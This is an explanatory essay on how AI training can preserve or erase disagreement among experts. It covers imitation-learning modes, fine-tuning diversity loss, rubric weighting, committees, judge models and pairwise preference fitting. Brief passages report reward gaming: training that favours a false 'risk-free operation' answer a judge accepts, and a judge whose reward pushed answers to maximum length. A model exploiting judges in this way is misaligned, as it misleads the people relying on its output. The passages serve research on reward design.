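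Datres and colleagues generalise this by bounding the number of modes that can each receive more than a set share of a policy's probability. The upper limit is 1 plus a multiple of *L*/Δ, where Δ is the distance between modes and *L*, the Lipschitz constant, is the fastest rate at which the action can change with the noise. Techniques that stabilise training by keeping *L* small therefore also push the policy towards fewer modes.

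In two of the simulated tasks, with 2 and 4 valid routes, the trained flow policy made sharp transitions between routes and succeeded in 100% and 99% of runs. In the other two, with 16 routes each, the transitions were gentler, and around half of the noise between neighbouring routes led to invalid paths. Success fell to 47% and 41% even though the policy had learned nearly all the routes. Plain regression, which outputs the average path, failed every run of all four tasks.

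### When the data show only one path

Even a policy that can represent two modes must learn from its training data that there are two. If each patient has only one demonstration, the policy can learn this only from similar patients whose specialists made different choices.

Asking three specialists about each patient helps only somewhat. Six of the ten favour surgery and four favour drugs. Of the 120 possible panels of three, 20 have all three members favouring surgery and 4 have all three favouring drugs, so one panel in five shows only a single plan. In another 36, two of the three favour drugs. In total, a third of the panels have a majority for drugs, the plan that most of the ten reject.

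Comparing similar patients doesn't always reveal disagreement between experts, because a flexible model can attribute the different treatments to incidental differences in the records. If one patient "reports" pain and received surgery, while a nearly identical patient "complains of" pain and received drugs, the model can fit both records exactly by using the verb to predict the treatment. It then confidently recommends a single treatment for each patient, and changes its recommendation when the wording changes.

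Something similar seems to happen in robotics. Many researchers had credited the success of diffusion and flow policies to their ability to capture several modes. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested this on 28 benchmarks by giving plain regression the same network designs as those policies. Regression did about as well on most tasks and fell behind by more than 5% on only a handful, which demanded high precision.

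The researchers also looked for modes directly in situations chosen for their ambiguity, such as a block that a robot could push around from either side. Flow policies produced one cluster of actions in these situations. The researchers then replaced a random action with the average of 64 samples, which should have sharply lowered success if the policy had learned two distinct modes. Success fell only slightly, from 97% to 95% on the block task and from 80% to 76% on a difficult insertion task.

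Datres and colleagues reached a similar result by estimating the number of modes in the demonstrations. Their method groups nearby situations and counts the clusters of actions that followed. On the simulated tasks, its estimates were close to the true counts of 2, 4, 16 and 16. On five standard robot benchmarks, it found between 1.0 and 1.2 modes on average, although several earlier papers had used these benchmarks to test multimodal policies. The researchers also recorded their own task, in which a surgical robot could grasp tissue in two ways. The estimate for this task was 2.3 modes over the longer of two time spans. Regression averaged the two grasps and never succeeded, while a latent-variable policy that had collapsed to one grasp succeeded 85% of the time.

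Pan and colleagues attribute the missing modes to sparse data, since a high-dimensional dataset rarely contains two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. These results therefore don't show that the human demonstrators all behaved alike. In a simulated kitchen, the demonstrators did chores in different orders, and regression reproduced about as much variety as the flow policy did. The regression policy apparently learned to switch between orders in response to small differences in what it observed, much as the hypothetical medical model responds to a verb.

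### Asking again about the same situation

One remedy for sparse data is to record several actions for exactly the same situation. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, tested this on an artificial task with four equally likely modes. Each dataset had 1,000 recorded actions, covering 1,000 situations with one action each, 100 situations with ten each, or ten situations with 100 each.

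All three policies largely memorised their training data. The policy trained on one action per situation stuck to a single mode in each, and increasing the samples from 10 to 100 uncovered hardly any others. With 100 actions per situation, the policy spread its probability almost evenly over the four modes. Policies trained on 10 or 100 actions per situation also did better in new situations, although their advantage shrank as the situations became less like the training data. With a budget of 100,000 actions, one action per situation was enough, because the policy could learn the four modes by comparing neighbouring situations.

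The researchers then simulated a robot that unloads boxes from a truck. Both training sets had 370,000 examples, but in one of them, at randomly selected moments, the demonstrator had chosen an action ten times from the same state. In one test situation with four possible grasps, the policy trained on repeated choices produced three of them in ten samples, while the conventional policy produced the same grasp each time. Adding random noise to the conventional policy or its training data made its actions more varied but did not recover the demonstrator's alternatives as well. Collecting the repeated choices took about 30 times as much computation.

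The demonstrator was a computer program that makes random choices, so running it ten times reveals its full range. Ten answers from one specialist would mostly reflect her occasion noise, so the developer has to give the same case to different specialists to capture disagreement between them.

### Pooling agreement and separating conflict

The specialists disagree about treatment, but they may well agree about the diagnosis, the tests to order and what to tell the patient. Training a separate model on each specialist's demonstrations preserves every plan but leaves each model with a tenth of the data. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues propose a compromise called MA-BC (Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning). The algorithm pools all the experts' demonstrations, leaving out situations in which at least two experts in the data chose different actions. It then trains one policy per expert on that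 expert's own demonstrations plus the pool.

The shortfall of expert ℓ's policy from the best possible trade-offs is at most proportional to

$$C_\ell\,\frac{\text{situations where all experts agree}}{N} + \frac{\text{situations where some differ}}{N_\ell},$$

where *N* is the total number of demonstrated actions, $N_\ell$ is the number from that expert, and $C_\ell$ measures how well the combined data cover the shared situations that this expert meets. Say there are 1,000 situations, the experts agree in 950 of them, and each of ten experts supplies 1,000 actions. If they all meet the shared situations equally often, then $C_\ell$ is 1 and the bound is 950/10,000 + 50/1,000 = 0.145. Separate training would give 1,000/1,000 = 1, almost seven times as much. If the other experts never meet some of the situations that this one does, $C_\ell$ can rise to 10 and the advantage disappears. Sheebaelhamd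 and colleagues also prove that no method that learns a policy for each expert from such data can do better in the worst case, apart from a constant factor.

In three small simulated worlds, each with two experts who pursued different rewards, cloning the experts' pooled demonstrations never reached the best trade-offs, however much data was used. Cloning each expert separately did reach them, but MA-BC did so with less data.

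The method has the same sampling problem when applied to the ten specialists. If only one specialist has seen each patient, the algorithm finds no conflicts and pools all the demonstrations. It also treats every expert as optimal, so if a specialist relies on an outdated mortality figure, the policy learned from her keeps the mistake. In its basic form, the method assumes that each expert always acts the same way in the same situation, so a single slip by a real person would mark that situation as a conflict.

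Text adds another difficulty because two patient files are almost never identical, so someone has to decide which ones count as the same situation. The researchers faced this problem with a simulated drone, whose position and speed vary continuously. They pooled actions from situations within a chosen distance of each other, as long as the actions were also close enough, though this version of their method has no proof. A larger distance helped when data were scarce but introduced errors when data were plentiful.

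### Language models trained on one answer or several

Language models have an advantage over most robot policies because they have read arguments for both surgery and drugs before fine-tuning. The lesson about sparse data probably still applies, since most fine-tuning datasets pair each prompt with one answer. The loss on such a prompt is lowest when the model gives the recorded answer a probability of 100%, and the 60/40 optimum applies only if the model generalises across prompts. Pan and colleagues point out that a robot needs just one action that works. A model meant to preserve expert disagreement must also keep the other workable answers, so regression's success on robot benchmarks is weak evidence about professional advice.

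Fine-tuning narrows what language models write. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared six models before and after fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions. They scored, from 0 to 100, how much the wording of several answers to the same prompt overlapped. On short open-ended prompts, scores rose from between 8 and 32 before fine-tuning to between 36 and 47 afterwards. Quality also improved, so some of the lost variety was probably poor text. The researchers attribute the narrowing to the model learning too little from rare patterns in the new data and losing some of its earlier knowledge. Both could make the model less likely to produce a plan that a minority of specialists favour.

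More training on the same answers can make the narrowing worse. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) followed a small model, Gemma-2-2B, as it trained on school mathematics. As training went on, the model's 100 attempts at a problem increasingly converged on a single line of reasoning. Some of this narrowing is desirable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers. To allow for that, *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) calculates how varied a model's moves in a game could be at its level of accuracy. Most of the fine-tuned models lost variety faster than their gains in accuracy required, mainly in the first few passes through the data.

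Models can also lose variety after fine-tuning on demonstrations. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) estimates that the effective number of distinct answers among 16 samples fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 over post-training. Models trained to reason at length lost most of their variety in supervised fine-tuning, while ordinary instruction-following models lost more of it later, during training on pairwise preferences.

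Some researchers have changed the loss to limit the damage. Klypa and Cherednichenko's TOFU loss gives more weight to tokens to which the model still assigns low probability, and pushes the model less toward certainty. It lowered the overlap score on short prompts to between 16 and 24, but quality also fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, encourage variety only at tokens that allow alternatives, and report gains of one to two points on mathematics after a later stage of reinforcement learning.

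A tuned model can keep more of the original model's variety and still not match the specialists' split. The original model's probabilities come from whatever people have written about surgery and drugs, and ten specialists may divide quite differently. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compared models with recorded distributions, mostly of human answers. Ordinary instruction tuning made the match worse, but the untuned models put only about half of their probability on valid answers. A fine-tuning method designed to match distributions did better than the untuned model in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one.

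The more direct approach is to train on several answers to each prompt. *Learning to vary* (2025) trained two language models on the words different people chose to continue the same passage, and both then reproduced human variation better. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, used whole answers. On a set of instructions, they raised the number of randomly chosen answers per prompt from 1 to 16, and all seven models became steadily better at predicting unseen answers. Going from one answer to two reduced the prediction loss by 10.1% for programming problems, where valid solutions vary widely, and by 1.3% to 2.6% on three other datasets.

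Part of that gain may come from having more training data. In a smaller experiment, Amin and colleagues wrote four paraphrases of each prompt. Adding four distinct answers lowered the loss from 1.691 to 1.616, while adding four near-duplicates lowered it to 1.630, so only about a fifth of the improvement came from the answers being distinct. A drop in average loss also doesn't show whether the model has kept a particular minority plan. A diagnostic in *LP-SFT* (2026) comes closer by counting the tokens to which the original model gave a probability of at least 5% and the fine-tuned model gives less than 0.1%. None of these experiments used conflicting plans by qualified professionals.

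The choice of answers matters as well as their number. Amin and colleagues found that selecting answers at random preserved the mix, whereas keeping the highest-scoring ones produced the least variety and the worst predictions. They prove that if one kind of answer dominates the top scores, a larger pool of candidates makes the bias worse. If a grader slightly prefers surgery, a developer who collects many plans and keeps the few that the grader scores highest could end up with no drug plans.

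The same researchers give a formula for the best number of answers per prompt on a fixed budget:

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{V_{y \mid x}}{V_x} \cdot \frac{C_p}{C_r}}.$$

Here $V_{y \mid x}$ is how much the loss varies between answers to the same prompt, $V_x$ is how much it varies between prompts, and $C_p$ and $C_r$ are the costs of a prompt and of an answer. For the programming problems the ratio of variances was 1.1, so if a prompt cost ten times as much as an answer, the best number of answers per prompt would be about three. Those costs make sense when a model writes the answers. With specialists they are probably reversed, because a hospital already has the patient files and the expert's time is expensive. If an answer costs four times as much as a file, the formula gives about 0.5, which in practice means one answer per patient. But the formula is for estimating the average loss across all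 prompts as precisely as possible. A developer who wants to know where specialists disagree has to pay for second and third opinions, even though they are an inefficient way to estimate that average.

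## Rubric criteria and weights, from one author or a committee

A specialist's rubric can score any number of answers, including ones she never thought of, whereas a demonstration provides only one. This makes efficient use of her time, but it also means that her view of a case affects how every answer the model tries during training is scored. It therefore matters whether a colleague would have written the same criteria.

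### From the author's list to a reward

Give each criterion *i* a weight $w_i$, and let $m_i$ be 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

$$s = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right),$$

the same weighted share as before, except that clipping turns a negative result into 0. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, clip the score of every answer, while Akyürek and colleagues clip only a model's average over all questions.

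The difference matters in training. The rubric by one of the six specialists who favour surgery gives +6 for the right diagnosis, +10 for recommending surgery and −8 for recommending waiting. An answer that recommends waiting scores −0.125 if its diagnosis is right and −0.5 if it is wrong. If the developer clips each answer's score at 0, both score 0, and training no longer favours the right diagnosis among answers that recommend waiting.

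In training, a judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the resulting score becomes the reward. Developers commonly feed it into group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to the same prompt. The advantage of answer *j*, with reward $R_j$, is

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Only score differences within the group matter, so a judge that takes 0.2 off every answer changes nothing. Level noise therefore does little harm, but pattern noise can change which answers get a positive advantage.

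Scoring answers with a rubric involves three value judgments. The first is which criteria to include, for instance whether an answer has to discuss waiting at all. The second is how to weight them, which determines how avoiding a 3% risk of death compares with a longer life afterwards. The third is what counts as meeting a criterion, which is usually left to a judge model. "Explains the risk of the operation" might require a mortality figure, or just a remark that all operations carry some risk. Experts who accept the same medical facts can differ on all three.

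### When two authors reverse the weights

Suppose two specialists agree that an answer should treat the cause of the illness and avoid procedural risk. The first gives these criteria weights of 8 and 4, and the second gives them 4 and 8. Surgery meets only the first criterion, and drugs meet only the second.

| The answer | Author 1 | Author 2 | Averaged weights (6 and 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends surgery | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
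| Recommends drugs | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Claims to do both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Whether surgery or drugs ranks higher depends on which author sets the weights. Averaging the two authors' weights produces a tie, just as it would if both authors were indifferent. If the policy writes eight answers, four for surgery and four for drugs, they all score 0.5, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

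Suppose one of the eight answers instead describes an operation that removes the cause without risk. No such operation exists, but the judge accepts the claim. This answer has an advantage of about 2.5 and the other seven have −0.35 each, so training favours the one answer that both authors would call false.

One defence is to penalise false statements, though this only helps when the judge recognises them as false. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had the judge mark each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), and averaged the marks. With the two criteria above, the false answer gets +1 for treating the cause and −1 for its claim about risk, an average of 0. An honest recommendation to operate gets 0.5 if the judge marks the avoidance of risk as missing. The change raised their model's score on HealthBench-Hard, the 1,000 most difficult conversations in HealthBench,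 from 32.7 to 36.4 out of 100.

Weights don't always matter this much. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) compared rubric scores with human verdicts on 2,000 pairs of search results. Agreement was 79.3% with the original weights and 79.0% with equal ones, while removing the negative criteria lowered it to 72.8%. If the better result also meets more of the criteria, almost any positive weights will rank it higher. Weights decide the outcome when each answer meets a criterion that the other fails, which is common in professional disputes, and an average over 2,000 pairs can hide such cases.

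Equal weights are a value judgment too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) arrange more than 100 health criteria in a tree and divide the weight equally at each branch, to avoid the biases of setting weights by hand. The weights then depend on how the criteria are grouped. If safety and communication were two equal branches, with ten criteria under safety and two under communication, each communication criterion would weigh five times as much as each safety criterion. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial tasks, instead constrains the distribution of weights. Its automated checks test whether about half of the positive weights are 1, 30% are 2 and the rest are 3 or more, so an author who thinks most of her criteria are essential has little room to give them all high weights.

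### What PRBench's checks establish

PRBench shows how much checking a careful single-author rubric receives. Its 182 contributors wrote 1,100 questions, 600 in finance and 500 in law, and 19,356 criteria in total. The law contributors all have law degrees, and those in finance have a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience.

Before choosing a weight, the author places each criterion on one of six levels, from "critically important" (+8 to +10) to "critically detrimental" (−8 to −10). Each criterion should test one thing, and most readers should be able to agree on whether an answer meets it. Authors also try to name the country or state whose law applies, which removes one source of disagreement. A second expert then reviews and edits the finished rubric, so her edits show what she would change in it but not what she would have written from scratch.

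The two checks by Akyürek and colleagues measured different things. In the first, experts who had not written the task judged whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and the endorsement rate was 93.9%. In the second, which covered 101 tasks, two experts decided whether answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met the criteria, and their kappa was only 0.589. A lawyer may accept that an answer should explain the risk of losing but dispute whether a vague warning does so.

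A high endorsement rate doesn't show that experts agree on the weights. Authors 1 and 2 would each endorse both of the other's criteria, an endorsement rate of 100%, but would still rank surgery and drugs in opposite orders because they weight the criteria differently.

The endorsement rate doesn't reveal omissions either. Suppose two lawyers each write 15 criteria for the same question, with five in common, and each accepts 14 of the other's 15. The endorsement rate is 93%, close to PRBench's figure, but the lists share only five of 25 distinct criteria. A developer would have to ask both lawyers to write their rubrics before seeing each other's to find this out.

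### Rubrics written separately for the same case

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*. They studied an AI system that turns recordings of consultations into medical notes. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians independently compared three to five versions of the note, picked the best and the worst, and each wrote a weighted rubric, typically with five criteria. The researchers accepted a rubric only if a judge model using it always scored the clinician's best note above the worst across three scoring runs. Each accepted rubric therefore reproduced at least one of its author's preferences, and PRBench has no such check.

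The judge then scored ten notes per case with each rubric. The researchers compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Across seven versions of the software, the median tau was between 0.38 and 0.57. Ignoring ties, two clinicians' rubrics ranked roughly 69% to 79% of pairs in the same order, compared with an expected 50% for unrelated rankings.

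Some of the shortfall has causes other than different professional views. The three lowest figures come from the last three versions, when median scores had reached about 95% and there was little difference left to rank. Noise in the judge probably contributed less, because two scores for the same note and rubric were usually identical. Other features of the study made agreement easier. Authors could start from a pre-filled draft, every rubric had to include criteria on completeness and repetition, and the task was to record a consultation faithfully. Clinicians choosing between surgery and drugs might well agree less.

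Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a less direct comparison in *ClinConsensus*, a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases with 30 equally weighted criteria each. Hospital physicians answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded the answers. On average, an answer met only ten of the 30 criteria. This suggests that a list of 30 requirements goes well beyond what a doctor would think to write unprompted, and that somebody had to choose what to add. It doesn't show that the physicians rejected the other 20, since people leave out much of what they know and the benchmark had kept only cases on which AI models did poorly.

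An author might also write a different rubric on another day. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) measured this for a language model that wrote three rubrics for each programming task from identical instructions. A judge scored 400 pieces of code five times with each rubric. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.081 between rubrics and 0.020 between repeated judgments with the same rubric. The three sets of rubrics were about equally accurate on average but did well on different tasks.

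Variation between one person's attempts at the same rubric is the counterpart of occasion noise. Shah and colleagues compared different clinicians but did not have the same clinician write twice, so their figures combine stable differences of opinion with variation between one clinician's attempts.

### What a committee keeps

Committees are meant to make a rubric less dependent on one author. OpenAI's HealthBench contains both individual and collective work. The company had 262 physicians contribute to rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in total. Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 consensus criteria apply to many and cover general matters such as referring emergencies, asking for missing context and expressing uncertainty.

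One subset, HealthBench Consensus, contains only the 3,671 conversations with at least one consensus criterion that rewards good behaviour. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the subset as useful for checking a model's behaviour against physician consensus.

The consensus criteria leave out most of the detail in HealthBench rubrics. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these rubrics to grade Google's AI-written search summaries on 3,474 questions. Physicians had written 35,028 of the criteria for a particular conversation, or about ten per question. Only 6,152 were shared consensus criteria, or fewer than two per question.

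Experts can agree on a criterion and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. In the HealthBench data, physicians applying these same 34 consensus criteria split on 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found the highest rate of disagreement, 30.0%, for the criteria on seeking context.

The effect of a committee also depends on its voting threshold. Suppose the ten specialists vote on which criteria to include, and each criterion that passes gets the same weight.

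| Criterion | Votes | Simple majority | At least eight votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct diagnosis | 10 | Keep | Keep |
| Ranks drugs above waiting | 10 | Keep | Keep |
| Explains the main surgical risk | 9 | Keep | Keep |
| Recommends surgery first | 6 | Keep | Drop |
| Recommends drugs first | 4 | Drop | Drop |

With a simple majority, a good answer that recommends surgery can score 4/4, while an equally careful one that recommends drugs can score at most 3/4, so the committee has imposed the majority's view. With a threshold of eight, both can score 3/3, because the rubric includes only what nearly everyone accepts and leaves the choice of treatment open.

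Small panels make the threshold unreliable. If a developer picks three of the ten specialists at random and requires unanimity, all three will favour the same treatment in 20% of panels, and a disputed recommendation will look like a consensus. The criterion on surgical risk, which nine of the ten support, will fail in 30% of panels.

There are still good reasons to set a high threshold. A wrong criterion affects every answer the policy writes for that prompt, and a vote makes one author's errors less likely to end up in the rubric. It also seems fair to hold a model to standards the whole profession accepts, and hard to justify marking it down for advice that four in ten specialists would give.

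Zhu and colleagues provide some experimental support, using language models as the committee. Three models each proposed 20 to 30 criteria for a medical question. A fourth removed errors, grouped criteria with the same meaning and kept only those that all three had proposed. A small model scored 32.7 on HealthBench-Hard when trained on these rubrics, and 23.6 to 26.0 when trained on rubrics from a single generator. Two medical experts who did not know where the criteria came from also rated those from the full process as more clinically relevant.

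The benefit was uneven. The average over six medical benchmarks was 49.3, barely above the best single-generator result of 48.9, and accuracy at following explicit instructions fell from more than 80% with any single generator to 45%. Part of the gain could also have come from the fourth model removing errors. Agreement among three language models may reflect similar training data more than agreement among doctors.

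A later step in training can decide a question that the committee left open. In Zhu and colleagues' full method, if all eight answers in a group get the same score, a judge model compares them in pairs and picks the better one overall, mainly on medical correctness. Breaking ties this way raised the HealthBench-Hard score further, to 39.0, and restored much of the lost ability to follow instructions. But if the tie is between four good arguments for surgery and four for drugs, the judge's preference decides a question that the committee deliberately left out.

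Other committees settle on the criteria through discussion. Zhang and colleagues' tree of health criteria came from a panel under a lead physician, which reviewed 4,000 real user questions and jointly decided on the structure. Six other experts judged the same answers by the standards of their profession, and their judgments agreed closely with the tree's scores, with a kappa of 0.787 compared with 0.431 for an earlier method that used broad principles. That supports the panel's choice of criteria, but the final tree doesn't record what individual members wanted to include.

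Some researchers replace the committee with simulated experts. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 create five expert personas for each task, such as a cardiologist, a paramedic and a compliance officer for emergency heart care. Each persona votes on whether a criterion is essential. If $n_e$ of *N* members vote yes, the content validity ratio is

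$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}.$$

Each criterion has a value from −1 to 1, and Aich and colleagues treat criteria with a positive value as core requirements. For the ten specialists, "recommends surgery first" would get 0.2 and "recommends drugs first" would get −0.2, so this cut-off amounts to a majority vote.

Aich and colleagues compared these votes with the weights in rubrics by human experts. Of 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, ten tended to give more weight to criteria that the panel considered less essential. The researchers call these weights backwards, which assumes that the panel is right. The five personas come from one model and differ in job title, so they may tend to favor the same criteria. A human author who weights criteria differently may have made a mistake or may belong to a school of thought that rarely appears in the model's output.

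Disputed material can also disappear before any committee votes. *Xpertbench* (2026), which presents 1,346 professional tasks, rejected tasks that relied on subjective preference. FinProBench has two evaluators score the same work and revises or removes criteria on which they often disagree. Revision can fix ambiguous wording, but removal discards a criterion whether the evaluators disagreed about its wording or about good practice.

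The resulting criteria mostly follow settled guidance. *Position* (2026), a paper on how medical AI research neglects treatment outcomes, compared 985 clinical criteria from a later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, with medical guidelines. A language model did most of the matching, with manual checks. Guidelines supported 881 criteria, contradicted 28 and did not cover 67. The remaining nine concerned questions on which the guideline reported a lack of consensus or evidence. The 28 contradictions may be errors or deliberate departures from the guidelines, and requiring guideline support for every criterion would remove them in either case.

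### Judge models with differences of their own

Even after the criteria and weights are final, the judge decides what counts as meeting them. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, judge research reports by three AI systems against 931 expert-written criteria. The judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about depth or listing the required items. Both ranked the same system first, but its lead over the runner-up was statistically significant under only one judge.

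In PRBench, two of the three tested judge models agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.603 and 0.605. Such a judge can reasonably replace a second grader, but it will also decide borderline cases in its own way, and in training it does so thousands of times.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small model using the same medical rubrics with each of five judges. HealthBench scores rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, so the best judge produced about twice the improvement of the worst. With another judge, gpt-oss-120b, the share of answers that reached a 4,000-character limit rose from 4% to 97%, so training in effect rewarded length, although no expert had written a criterion for it.

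Averaging two judges' ratings gave a score of 0.307, compared with 0.296 and 0.338 from using either judge alone. The score rose to 0.347 when the researchers also neutralised the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most, by giving each one the average reward of the others in its group so that its advantage was zero. This is sensible if one judge has made a mistake, but it would also remove a real dispute from training, such as when one judge marks an answer down for recommending surgery and the other rewards it for the same reason.

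The choice of judge matters much less when there is an official answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six inexpensive judges grade answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and the identity of the judge only 0.2%. Lin then removed the detailed criteria for 12 of the questions but kept the official answers, and the judges' reliability hardly changed (an intraclass correlation of 0.888, compared with 0.880). When Lin removed the official answers too, it fell to 0.628.

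Professional questions often have no official answer, but developers can treat an expert's answer as the reference. If one of the six specialists who favor surgery writes it, the judges may agree almost perfectly that surgery is right. Their agreement would show that they can apply her answer, and they would agree just as much if one of the four had written the reference.

### Rubrics that accept more than one route

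A rubric can allow different approaches. One PRBench criterion gives +7 to an answer that names at least two of six ways for a bank to time its payments, so answers with different tactics can earn the same points. Another criterion in the same rubric gives +7 for stating the "correct order" for using two kinds of borrowing, and a treasurer who preferred a different order would not earn those points.

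For the ten specialists, an either-or criterion could give full marks for recommending surgery or drugs, as long as the answer explains the choice. This works for a single decision but can fail when decisions depend on each other. In the discussion of demonstrations, one plan was to stop the blood thinner and operate, and the other was to continue it and start the drug. If one either-or criterion covers the blood thinner and another covers the treatment, an answer that stops the blood thinner and starts the drug gets full marks, although no specialist would recommend it.

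Keeping a complete rubric for each plan avoids this. Suppose each rubric has two criteria of equal weight.

| The answer | Surgery rubric | Drug rubric | Average | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the blood thinner and operates | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Continues the blood thinner and starts the drug | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Stops the blood thinner and starts the drug | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

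The higher of the two scores can distinguish either coherent plan from the mixture, but the average can't. Shah and colleagues keep two rubrics for every case, so a developer could calculate both the higher score and the average from data like theirs. Each rubric takes a clinician about 18 minutes, which costs $29.50 at the $100 an hour that Shah and colleagues assume, so a developer could afford a second one for at least some cases.

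Taking the higher score also has drawbacks. One careless or very lenient rubric can let a bad answer through, so each rubric needs checking before it joins the set. In the earlier example, an answer that falsely claims to treat the cause without any risk would still win. The higher score also gives a route supported by one specialist the same credit as a route supported by six. A policy that always recommends surgery earns full marks, as does one that always recommends drugs, so training on this reward does nothing to preserve both recommendations.

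## Pairwise labels and the single score fitted to them

Comparing two answers is quicker for a specialist than writing a plan or a rubric, but the resulting label doesn't record her reasons. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. One evaluator cares most about accuracy, another wants the reply to refer the user to an expert, and a third wants it to reduce the user's anxiety. They may pick different replies, or the same reply for different reasons, and the labels show only which reply each one picked.

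### From votes to a score gap

The developer has to turn these labels into one score per answer. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that the chance of an evaluator preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}.$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%. To fit the scores, the developer adds up the following loss over all the labels and minimises the total:

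$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Take only the comparison of surgery with drugs, and let *d* be the score for surgery minus the score for drugs. With all ten specialists' votes, the average loss is

$$-0.6 \log \sigma(d) - 0.4 \log \sigma(-d).$$

This is the cross-entropy from fine-tuning on demonstrations, with σ(*d*) in place of *p*. It is again lowest when σ(*d*) = 0.6, so the gap is *d* = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

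A majority label replaces the ten votes with a single verdict for surgery. The loss is then −log σ(*d*), which is 0.51 at a gap of 0.41, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so the data place no limit on the gap. In practice training stops and developers often penalise extreme scores, but neither limit comes from the specialists' votes. The unanimous preference for drugs over waiting produces the same loss function. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that treats labels as votes, reports that many prominent systems reduce votes to a majority in this way.

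The verdict also depends on which specialists vote. If a developer asks three at random, there is a one-in-three chance that most of them will prefer drugs and the developer will store "drugs" instead of "surgery".

Larger panels make the stored verdict more reliable but can exaggerate the consensus. Suppose the developer has many similar patients, draws a new panel for each and keeps only the majority labels. A gap of 0.41 would match the actual split. With panels of three, two thirds of the labels favour surgery, so the fitted gap is ln 2, or 0.69. It rises to 1.04 with panels of five and 1.61 with panels of seven.

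### Divided experts or indifferent ones

Even a gap of exactly 0.41 is ambiguous. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) analyses what a developer can learn when evaluators are anonymous and must pick one of two answers. In its model, very different professions, such as the three below, can produce the same 60/40 vote.

| The profession | First vote | Share who switch when asked again | Share who would call it a tie |
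|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure and picks surgery 60% of the time | 60/40 | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always pick surgery and 40% always pick drugs | 60/40 | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always pick surgery and 80% see no difference, so they toss a coin | 60/40 | 40% | 80% |

Saravanan and colleagues work out the full range of possibilities. Code a vote for surgery as +1 and a vote for drugs as −1, and let μ be the average, which is 0.2 here. Let α be the share of responses that would be ties or abstentions if the form allowed them. Let τ be the persistent disagreement, meaning the variance between people in their average response. Forced choices reveal μ but leave open every combination with

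$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu| \quad \text{and} \quad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

In the example, α could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8 and τ anywhere from 0 to 0.96. More votes of the same kind don't narrow either range.

Asking the same people twice reveals τ, which is twice the difference between how often two people disagree with each other and how often one person disagrees with herself. In the profession with two settled camps, τ is 2 × (0.48 − 0) = 0.96. Allowing ties reveals α. Asking twice is enough to tell the three rows of the table apart, but a developer who wants to know both τ and α generally needs to ask twice and allow ties.

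The result assumes that a specialist's two responses are independent, apart from the influence of her settled view on both. Real specialists may violate this assumption, since one who remembers her earlier vote may repeat it to be consistent and seem more settled than she is. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data that they built from their own proofs.

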